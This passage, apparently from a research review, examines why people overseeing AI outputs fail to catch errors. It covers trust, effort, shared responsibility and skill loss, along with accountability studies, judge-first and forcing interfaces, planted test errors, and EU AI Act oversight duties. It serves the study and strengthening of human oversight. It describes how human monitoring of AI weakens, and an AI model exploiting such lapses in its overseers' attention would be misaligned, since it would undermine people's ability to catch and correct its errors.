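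Trust was also the strongest predictor of who followed the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's pooled data. Among people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, the odds of following that answer, rather than rejecting it and solving the problem, were about 4.4 times as high for each standard deviation of additional trust. Those odds fell by a factor of 2.7 for each standard deviation of reasoning ability, and by a factor of 2.2 for each standard deviation in how much people enjoy hard thinking. These are only correlations, and participants rated their trust after the task, so people who had relied on the chatbot may have reported more trust to justify having done so.

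When people accept a wrong answer from an AI, it can be impossible to tell afterwards whether they trusted it highly or had little at stake. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave management consultants a task that AI handled badly. Consultants with AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. They may have overrated the AI, or they may have judged it correctly and cared little about errors in an experiment. Telling them the AI's true error rate would help separate these explanations, because it should change the behaviour only of people who had misjudged the AI.

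Lijo tried a version of this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking nine figures in a brief against company filings. When the instructions gave the error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Its ability was the same in both conditions. The reviewer was a model working from explicit costs, not a person, but the result shows that a false belief about reliability can sharply reduce checking and let errors through, without any loss of skill or wish to avoid responsibility.

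Trust explains only part of why people lose scrutiny. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, as they should if they adjust their checking to how often it fails. But even with unreliable automation, they caught fewer failures than people doing the task by hand.

Effort probably explains some of the remainder. Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes, much as the rule assumes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Yet the same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, so a person who stops looking for evidence can still rely on their own first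 impression rather than defer to the AI.

Fading attention matters most in long shifts. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a paper on aviation, reports that people can't sustain effective attention for hours. That may partly explain why testers of Anthropic's coding agent refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but it can hardly explain why people follow a chatbot on seven short problems.

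Attention can also lapse while a person still appears to be working. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected and marked. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five in the last 80. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups moved the mouse over nearly the whole of each board, so the robot's partners seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them.

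The researchers attribute this to less mental effort, but practice could also explain it. By the time the robot began to miss defects, the students working alone had searched for 72 unmarked ones, while the robot had marked all 72 for the other students. Students also knew when they signed up whether they would work with a robot, so the groups may have differed from the start.

### Sharing responsibility for a check

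None of these experiments changed who was responsible, but a 2016 study of automation did, while keeping the task, the training and the effort of each check the same. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey put 36 people in charge of a simulated chemical plant. Each person had two other jobs besides watching an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers, for example reporting that a temperature was too high. They could verify each diagnosis by clicking on two raw readings.

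Half of the participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system and shared responsibility for it. People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and those who believed they had a partner fully checked 85.

Fatigue can't account for that difference, because both groups worked for about 48 minutes. Over that time, checking fell slightly among people with a partner and rose slightly among people without one. Trust in the machine can't easily explain the difference either, because the automation never failed in either group. The groups also did not differ significantly in how motivated they said they were.

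This is the closest test of the responsibility explanation, but having a partner also made each check less useful, because a diagnosis counted as checked for both people if either verified it. If a partner checks 59% of diagnoses, as the average participant in that group did, a participant's own checks are needed for only the other 41%, so checking less can be a sensible way to save effort.

A larger follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), makes that unlikely to be the full story. People with a partner again checked less than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. But those who had a partner and expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone.

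How much people reduce their effort also seems to depend on how good they think their partner is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier studies found no drop in effort when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that a poor partner could even make people work harder. People's effort seems to depend at least partly on whether they think their own check will make a difference. If they only wanted someone to share the blame, a poor partner should reduce their effort nearly as much as a good one.

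The partners in these control-room studies were also people, or participants believed they were. A machine might relieve an overseer of more or less responsibility than a person would. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people divide money jointly with either another person or a machine. Participants felt about as responsible and as guilty with a machine as with a person. This is evidence against the idea that machines reduce people's sense of responsibility more than other people do, but a machine may still reduce it as much as a human colleague does. Hüholt and Szech did find that people delegate a moral choice to an AI more readily than to a stranger, but their participants had no output to check.

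Social pressure can also change how much people defer without making them more discerning. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who had reason to worry about how others would see them followed an AI's recommendations less, even though the impression they made had no other consequences. Their accuracy fell because many of the recommendations they ignored were right.

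Experiments provide good evidence that people who have the skill to check a machine's work often fail to use it. Trust in the machine and the effort of checking explain this at least as well as a wish to avoid responsibility does. The control-room studies make that wish a plausible additional cause, but they tested students in a simulation, and no comparable experiment has tested it on people reviewing the work of modern AI.

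### How unwillingness becomes inability

Over a longer period, unwillingness to check leads to inability, because people who don't check get no practice at it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable, but together they erode the skill.

The rule shows how this could make a problem harder to reverse. Suppose the overseer who feels only half of the loss has stopped checking, and their chance of finding an error starts at 0.6 and falls by a tenth each year without practice. After three years it is about 0.44. If the employer then makes them feel the full loss, the gain from checking is about 2.2 and the cost is 2, so they start again. After four years the chance is about 0.39 and the gain is just under 2, so restoring responsibility no longer works without retraining, even though the original cause was unwillingness.

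Staying engaged may not be enough to build skill if the AI rarely fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who are less capable than the AI and learn both from its successes and from handling its failures. The largest share of the skill gap that a fully engaged worker can close in one period is:

φ × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the AI's reliability and φ is a constant for how fast people learn. The worker learns at a quarter of φ when the AI is 50% reliable, about an eleventh at 90%, and about a hundredth at 99%. Passive reliance slows learning further or reverses it. The model assumes that workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill, so it can't show whether experts lose theirs.

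Most of the evidence on whether unwillingness or inability comes first is about learners. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The effect depended on supervision, which suggests that students who could have done the work chose not to, and learned less as a result. This fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers who left the debugging to a chatbot did worst on questions about what they had learned.

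We don't know whether professionals become unwilling to check before they become unable to. Even the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may only have searched less carefully, without losing skill. The order could also be the reverse, because overseers may stop looking for errors if they doubt they would spot one.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary responsibility while holding trust, effort, skill and the usefulness of each check constant. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), a registered trial at Clemson University, is a partial test. It is varying the penalty for wrong answers on counting tasks, with and without an AI's recommendation. This can show how people respond to higher stakes, but not whether they avoid checking in order to avoid responsibility for the decision.

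To test whether people fail to scrutinize an AI's decisions because they are unwilling or because they are unable, researchers could ask them to review letters in which an AI accepts or refuses claims for travel refunds. The claimant's file would be one click away, and a wrong refusal would lose a real person money. Every reviewer would know that one letter in ten was wrong. Each letter would stay on the screen for the same time whether or not the reviewer opened the file, so skipping it would save little effort. Nobody else would review the letter, so every check would matter equally.

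The researchers would then randomly assign reviewers to one of three versions. The letter never names the reviewer in the first and always does in the second. In the third, it names the reviewer only if they opened the file, so opening it makes them answerable. Half of the reviewers in each version would first practise finding errors in such letters, while the rest practised something unrelated. At the end, all reviewers would have to read a further set of files in full and be paid for accuracy, to show how many errors they could find when they looked carefully.

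| Main cause of missed errors | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Reviewers feel too little of the loss | They open more files when the letter always names them |
| Reviewers don't want to own the decision | They open fewest files when only looking puts their name on the letter |
| Reviewers lack the skill | They open files but miss errors in them, and practice helps more than naming |
| Trust or effort | They open most files in every version, because they know the error rate and looking is easy |

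More than one of these results could appear at once, so the practice and the naming have to vary independently. Some reviewers should also see the same letters under a junior colleague's name. If they opened as few files for the colleague as for the AI, the problem would not be specific to machines, as critics of Qazi's trial with physicians suspected.

A single session couldn't show how unwillingness turns into lost skill. Researchers would need to follow working reviewers for a year or more, recording how often they open the files and regularly testing their skill without AI. They would also need a comparison group that never used AI. If reviewers stopped opening files well before their test scores fell, lack of practice would probably have caused the decline. If their scores fell first, or if the reviewers who stopped opening files already had low scores, inability would have come before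 unwillingness.

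## Making overseers answerable for their decisions

If overseers skip checks partly because nobody will ask them about it, an employer can interview them about their decisions, score them or put their names on the results. Psychologists have studied this kind of accountability since the 1980s, and a few have tested it on people working with machines. It can reduce errors, but its effect depends heavily on what people have to answer for and who is asking.

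### Errors with automated aids

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation that her group used in several experiments. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while also watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response, but the aid missed six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the experimenters had told them the gauges and map were always right.

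Afterwards, the students who had the aid rated how far it had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who gave higher ratings had made more errors of both kinds. This is rare direct evidence of a link between responsibility offloading and scrutiny, but it comes from only 39 students. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors. A student who had let the aid do the monitoring might also agree that it took over the responsibility, so the rating may describe their behaviour without explaining it.

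In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment that made students answerable for different parts of a task they did with an automated aid. Students answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Being answerable for speed or for the joystick task did not help. This makes sense for speed, because someone who must explain slow responses has good reason to obey the aid at once.

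Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other published experiment on accountability in people working with automation. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with a decision aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only when they were not held accountable.

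Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots accountable in a simulator, and their performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, double-checked the automation more. The researchers made that comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. Pilots also answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's questions may have added little.

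In another test by Wilkins, 40 people shared resources with an automated partner in a simulation. Those who expected an interview afterwards shared more. But the experimenter had told the others that nobody was collecting data, which may have made them try less. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which is a serious gap for a job that people do for years.

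These experiments used simple automated aids, and it is still unclear whether their results hold for people reviewing the work of a chatbot or a coding agent. Shaw and Nave used pay and feedback to get people to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers, but nobody had to justify an answer. The 2025 experiment on image concerns found that social pressure can change how much people rely on AI, but there is little evidence yet that it helps them tell good advice from bad.

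### Answering for the method or the result

Accountability does not always make people think better. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. According to Wilkins's summary, people usually benefit most when they learn that they will have to explain themselves before they make a decision, and when they don't know what their audience thinks. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of accountability make people more self-critical.

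People who don't know what their boss wants to hear have to think of objections from every side, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism, while those who do know can save effort by saying it. People also need to be told early that they will have to answer for a decision, because once they have committed themselves they tend to look for reasons why they were right.

Overseers usually know what their manager thinks. If the manager bought the AI system to save time and plainly wants its outputs approved, an overseer who has to explain each decision to that manager has a reason to approve them. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountable people often try harder, but that anticipating a third party's preferences can make their decisions worse.

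The effect of accountability also depends on whether people must justify how they decided (process accountability) or answer only for how things turned out (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews laboratory studies in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and waste less money on failing projects.

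One proposed reason is that people who answer only for results become anxious, think more rigidly and get no guidance on how to do better. People who answer for their method know they won't be blamed for bad luck if they can defend what they did, so they can admit doubts. An overseer judged on results may be reluctant to find a fault in this month's outputs if it suggests that last month's approvals were careless.

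Results are also a poor guide to how carefully an overseer works, because errors are rare. Suppose one output in 100 is wrong. An overseer who approves 50 outputs without reading any still has a 61% chance of letting no errors through (0.99^50). For an overseer who catches 60% of errors, the chance is 82%. An employer who looked only at results would find nothing wrong with most of the people who never checked, and would blame nearly a fifth of the careful ones.

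Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory findings fully apply to real organisations. The experiments usually left people to work out for themselves what a good method was, which made them think. Employers tend to write the method down, and people may then follow it without thinking, even when it is bad. People under process accountability were also usually interviewed, while some of those under outcome accountability only got a bonus for good results. Part of the benefit of process accountability may therefore have come from feeling that someone respected their views.

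Outcome accountability did better in a much longer experiment. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their method or both. The questions were about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. When each group's forecasts were averaged, the group answerable for accuracy had a Brier score of 0.277 (lower is better), compared with 0.297 for the group answerable for both and 0.330 for the group answerable for method.

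The advantage may have come partly from how the researchers scored the method. Half of the score measured activity, such as how many links people included in their written explanations and how many news stories they clicked on. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of those explanations. People answerable for their method did share knowledge more effectively, so other forecasters gained more from reading what they wrote.

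Forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy also received a score about three times a month, whenever a question was settled. Few overseers get feedback this often. A caseworker who wrongly accepts an AI's refusal of a claim may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals. It seems reasonable to judge overseers by their results when the right answer becomes known quickly and often, but when it rarely does, the employer has little to judge except how they decided.

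### Removing the overseer's choices

An employer can ask people to answer for their decisions while giving them software that leaves them little to decide. After each flight in the drone simulation by Faas and colleagues, participants explained their choice and learned whether it had saved the drone. Only those whom the AI had left with a single action were more accurate, and only they felt less responsible for the final crash.

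The researchers measured felt responsibility by asking participants how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." People with a single action also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood the situation less well.

Milder restrictions may help beginners. In a companion paper, *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) estimate that at the start, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two. By the ninth flight, the gap had almost disappeared.

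When designers leave people a real choice, people will sometimes choose badly. Removing that choice improves accuracy as long as the AI is right, but the person then contributes nothing and feels less responsible when the AI fails. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all in such cases.

A designer might try to avoid the dilemma by adding a second button that makes the overseer still seem to have a choice. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and, following Sterz and colleagues, argue that they should not satisfy the AI Act. Everyone in the simulation had one pseudo-choice, rejecting every action and doing nothing. People chose it in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it could not save the drone.

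Faas and colleagues conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but the appearance of a choice seems to have been enough. In the flight that participants rated, every action led to a crash, yet people with two or more actions felt more responsible than people with one. This makes the warning more urgent, since an employer could use a pseudo-choice to make overseers feel responsible for failures outside their control. Experience may also have mattered. People with several actions had usually caused crashes earlier, while people with one had seen that action work nine times and had good reason to suspect the system.

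The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how carefully they checked anything afterwards. The AI made no errors before the last flight, and the session ended after that flight. People with a single action found the task less meaningful as it went on, with their average rating falling from 4.96 to 4.53 out of 7, while ratings in the other groups rose slightly. Over months of real work, this loss of meaning could make people pay less attention, but ten short flights are too few to test this.

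Among people who had a choice, those who felt freer to decide were more accurate, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. But they learned the result of every flight, so doing well may have made them feel freer.

### Adding a second overseer

Employers often respond to missed errors by adding another reviewer. This helps less than expected if each reviewer relies on the other. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of a second person in the flight simulation, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for monitoring. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

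Across everyone in the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. If each independently followed 54% of the wrong instructions, both would follow only 29%, or 1.8 of the six.

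Pairs may have done no better because each person tried less hard when someone else was watching too, which psychologists call social loafing. But the co-pilots were busy with their sums, and one who noticed a problem had to tell the pilot in time. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

Telling students to check the aid did not significantly reduce errors either, whether they heard in training that they must verify every instruction or saw the word "Verify" next to each one. Students who learned specifically about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training and 3.31 for those told in training to verify. But they missed just as many events that the aid had failed to announce.

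The control-room experiment by Cymek and colleagues suggests that a second person can add little. People working alone checked 78% of the diagnoses. Two partners who each checked 59%, without coordinating, would together cover about 83%, so the employer would pay twice as many people to cover five more percentage points.

In the follow-up study, the drop in checking largely disappeared when people expected individual feedback, so employers who want two real checks should hold each reviewer separately accountable. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe one way to divide the work in intelligence agencies, with one person answerable for making an error and another for failing to catch it.

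### Accountability without the means to check

The main objection is that employers can easily demand accountability without giving overseers the time, information or authority to do the job. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls the result "procedural theater", in which a person is formally responsible but relies on the machine. When something goes wrong, that person becomes the scapegoat, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

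Lack of time alone can make it impossible for reviewers to check everything they are answerable for. Suppose a reviewer has 200 outputs to approve in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes six minutes. They can check 80 and must approve the other 120 unread. If they choose which to check at random and find 60% of the errors in those, they will catch 24% of all errors. A heavier penalty cannot raise that figure unless they can check faster or guess which outputs are likely to be wrong.

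Heavier penalties can also fail to reduce defensive deference. In the earlier example, rejecting the AI's advice was safer for the doctor only if the chance that the AI was wrong exceeded 71%. If a hospital doubles both penalties, the threshold stays at 71%, but the doctor has twice as much to lose by ignoring that threshold. A hospital could instead penalise doctors for failing to examine the evidence, whatever they then decided. The hospital's own penalties would then no longer make following the AI safer than rejecting it.

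Blaming people for not checking the evidence is fairer when they could easily have checked it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes between people who follow a machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence and people who know about that evidence but follow the machine anyway. According to the paper, negligence is a plausible charge against the first group. A radiologist who doesn't look at the scan on the screen belongs in that group, but a claims reviewer who would have to request the file from another department probably doesn't.

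Accountability can help meet some of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but not others. The table applies these conditions to someone who reviews an AI's decisions to refuse claims.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | What accountability adds |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Authority to reverse a refusal | Nothing |
| Knowledge of the situation | The claimant's file and the skill to judge it | A reason to read the file, if it is available |
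| Control over one's own actions, including attention | Enough time and rest | Some effort, until fatigue sets in |
| Intention to do the job properly | A reason to care whether the refusal is right | A strong reason, if the person asking wants accuracy |

An employer who supplies nothing in the first three rows has little right to blame the reviewer. A practical test is to give a careful expert the same cases, screen, authority and time. If the expert misses the errors too, the employer has to change the job before holding anyone accountable. If the expert catches errors that the usual reviewers miss, the employer still needs to find out whether those reviewers lack the skill or aren't looking, because accountability will help only those who aren't looking.

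## Interfaces, review routines and legal duties

Accountability does little for an overseer who is tired, can't judge the output or believes the machine is right. For these overseers, employers can change the design of the screen, how much practice people get and the order in which they see the evidence. Most of these changes take time, and some make people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

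### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One simple routine is to have overseers record their own answer before they see the machine's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this for accountants who use a language model. The software would hide the model's answer until the accountant had entered an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%.

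People who judge before seeing the machine's answer have to look at the evidence before it can influence them, and they practise the task every time. The record also shows when the machine changed their mind. But people may stick to a wrong first answer, and the accounting proposal does not determine which effect is stronger.

Wrong advice still misleads people who have already made their own judgment. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images and then saw an AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already recorded their own assessments moved about halfway towards the AI's answer (a mean weight of 0.51), and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. Neither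 result shows whether people would have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared showing clinicians an AI's opinion first with showing it second. Clinicians who saw it first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. The AI alone scored 87%, so most clinicians had more to gain by adopting its view than by keeping their own. The result might reverse with a weaker AI.

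Judging first may not help people notice that a system is getting worse, either. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with an AI whose reliability declined during the experiment. Half saw its recommendation first and half judged first. Afterwards, only three in each group mentioned the decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, ten who had seen the recommendation first and eight who had judged first said they had noticed.

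The physicians who judged first also lost confidence in their own unaided diagnoses, although those diagnoses had not become less accurate. They may have taken their disagreements with the AI as a sign that they were doing badly. Comparing their recorded first answers with the AI's would probably have shown the disagreement growing, so the record may be more useful to a safety officer than to the physician.

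The routine is harder to apply to agents, since nobody would write a whole program just to check an agent's. But a programmer can write down beforehand what the program should do in a few difficult cases, then compare what the agent's program does with those answers.

### Forcing a pause

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. Medicine already used others, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

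Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In some versions, its answer and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the answer, depending on the version.

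| Right ingredient picked | No AI | Answer shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Pictures the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People followed the AI's wrong answers 64% of the time when the answers appeared at once and 48% of the time in the forcing versions. Even with forcing, they did much worse on the pictures the AI got wrong than people working without AI. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over simply making them wait.

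Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing lost about as many correct answers when the AI was right as it gained when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the averages imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its answer at once and 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. These effects cancel out if the AI is wrong about 21% of the time (5 / 24). If the same effects held for a system that was wrong less often than that, forcing would lower overall accuracy. It could still be worthwhile where missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a right answer.

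Participants found the forcing versions more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). The more they liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do with it when the AI was wrong, so an employer who lets staff choose the interface may end up with the less safe one. Delays also add up, since a reviewer who waited 30 seconds for each of 200 outputs a day would spend 100 minutes waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing did more for people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI got a picture wrong, the share of their answers that were fully correct, including the best substitute, rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But the two groups gained similar amounts (21 and 17 points) on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove.

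Later tests of forcing designs have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and also mentions physicians who tire of alerts.

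Less evidence supports making people give a reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says the 2021 experiment showed that making users consider why a suggestion might be wrong helps, but none of that experiment's three forcing versions asked them to. An overseer who has to type a reason for every approval may also paste in the same sentence each time.

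### Making checks quicker and better aimed

Designers can also make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* reports five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. People have little reason to read an explanation that is as hard to follow as the original problem. In another experiment, people were better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis when it was broken into smaller goals and assumptions they could edit. Showing more of the AI's work can also help. Compared with no explanation, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers, and complete solutions reduced it further.

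Overseers also need to know which cases to check most carefully. In June 2026, the team behind the Qazi trial tested a nudge with 72 AI-trained physicians who used ChatGPT-5.1. The nudge showed how often the model is right in general (its base accuracy) and used a colour to show its confidence in each case. The accuracy figure can correct overconfidence in the model, and the colour can direct effort to the cases that need it most.

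The value of such a nudge depends on how closely the colours match the errors. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and a physician has time to check 20. A random 20 would include two of the errors on average, while the 20 marked as least certain might include seven. The other three errors would then carry a reassuring colour, and the physician might look at them less carefully than before. A useful nudge must therefore help people reject wrong advice without leading them to reject right advice or accept errors marked as certain.

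In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) warn that some measures against overreliance seem to make it worse by implying that the AI suits the task better than it does. A percentage or a coloured label could have that effect if it is based on tests with easier cases than the overseer sees.

### Planting known errors

Airport baggage screeners rarely see a real weapon. To keep them alert, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners straight away whether they caught each one. An employer could do the same for people who review AI outputs, by slipping in letters, scans or code changes with known faults.

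Planted errors give reviewers more reason to check. In the earlier example of errors that take ten hours to repair, a check was worth 18 seconds when one output in 1,000 was wrong and three minutes when one in 100 was. If an employer plants nine errors in every 1,000 outputs and scores reviewers on them as if they were real, reviewers have reason to spend about three minutes on each output. But real errors are no more common than before, so the employer pays for far more checking than avoiding the repairs would justify. That makes sense when a real error does much more harm than the reviewer would personally feel, such as letting a bomb onto a plane.

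Employers also get the known answers they need to measure override rates, though a few dozen are too few for a precise figure.

The evidence on planted errors is indirect for people who review modern AI. Pay and immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure its testers, not to train them. If planted errors all look alike, reviewers may learn to spot only those. The employer also has to remove every planted error before it reaches a patient or customer.

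### Practising without AI

None of these measures gives an overseer a skill they never had, and only judging a case before seeing the AI's answer keeps an existing skill in regular use. Employers can also keep skills in use by setting aside days without AI, or by having staff work through old cases without it and then showing them the right answers.

Working without AI can harm the people it would have helped. If colonoscopy software raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, as in the randomised trials, a clinic that switched it off for one patient in five would miss adenomas in one or two more patients in every 100. Practising on old cases avoids that harm and gives quicker feedback, but it takes paid time and can't teach the physical side of a procedure.

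There is little direct evidence on how much practice experts need. The doctors in Okumura's study kept doing some unaided work and their performance did not decline, but the study had no comparison group that stopped working unaided. The evidence for unaided practice is stronger for beginners, since programmers who learned without a chatbot were better at finding errors afterwards.

Beginners may not need to give up AI entirely. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people learned more when the AI gave only an explanation than when it also gave a recommendation. It also found that the link between thinking hard and avoiding overreliance is more complicated than researchers had assumed, so a method that teaches people well may not be the best one for helping them catch errors the same day.

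### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not specify what share of errors they should catch.

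It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Checking separately stops the two from relying on each other.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

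Under the amendment, companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support their learning. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14. Until the standards are available, companies can use guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, the agency that supervises AI in Spain.

### Who has to deal with automation bias

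The Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch because providers control the interface and instructions, while deployers control workload, training and staffing, which can also cause the bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have to address the causes they control.

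They also expect some providers to only add a warning. They argue that because the Act demands effective oversight, it should require measures that make the bias less likely. The evidence supports them, since 20 hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in the first Qazi trial, and an on-screen warning is unlikely to protect people better.

Providers could also make overseers distrust the system too much. A provider that fears a fine has reason to encourage doubt, and when overseers reject correct outputs as a result, the deployer and the people affected bear the consequences.

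Enforcement will be difficult, because a single bad decision rarely proves bias and people may disagree about which decisions were bad. Laux and Ruschemeier cite Langer's example of a provider that considers its hiring software fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. If the software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, it fails that test with a ratio of 75%. The employer may still think the result fair, and discrimination law may apply a different standard.

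They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what overseers were told and time stamps showing how long each decision took. Recorded first judgments and results on planted errors would be better evidence because they show how overseers respond when the machine is wrong.

The Act also leaves a gap by excluding some systems that only support a human assessment from the high-risk category and letting providers decide whether their systems qualify. People can defer to a system that only offers support, so Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption. Complying with Article 14 also doesn't guarantee that a decision counts as human under data protection law. The EU's top court has treated a credit score as an automated decision where the lender's choice depended decisively on it, even if staff could decide otherwise.

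Laux and Ruschemeier want the coming standards to make companies follow current research on how people work with AI, including research on algorithm aversion. The rules could then improve as the evidence does. But findings on measures such as forcing are still so mixed that a company could find a study to support almost any design.

### Whether to rely on overseers at all

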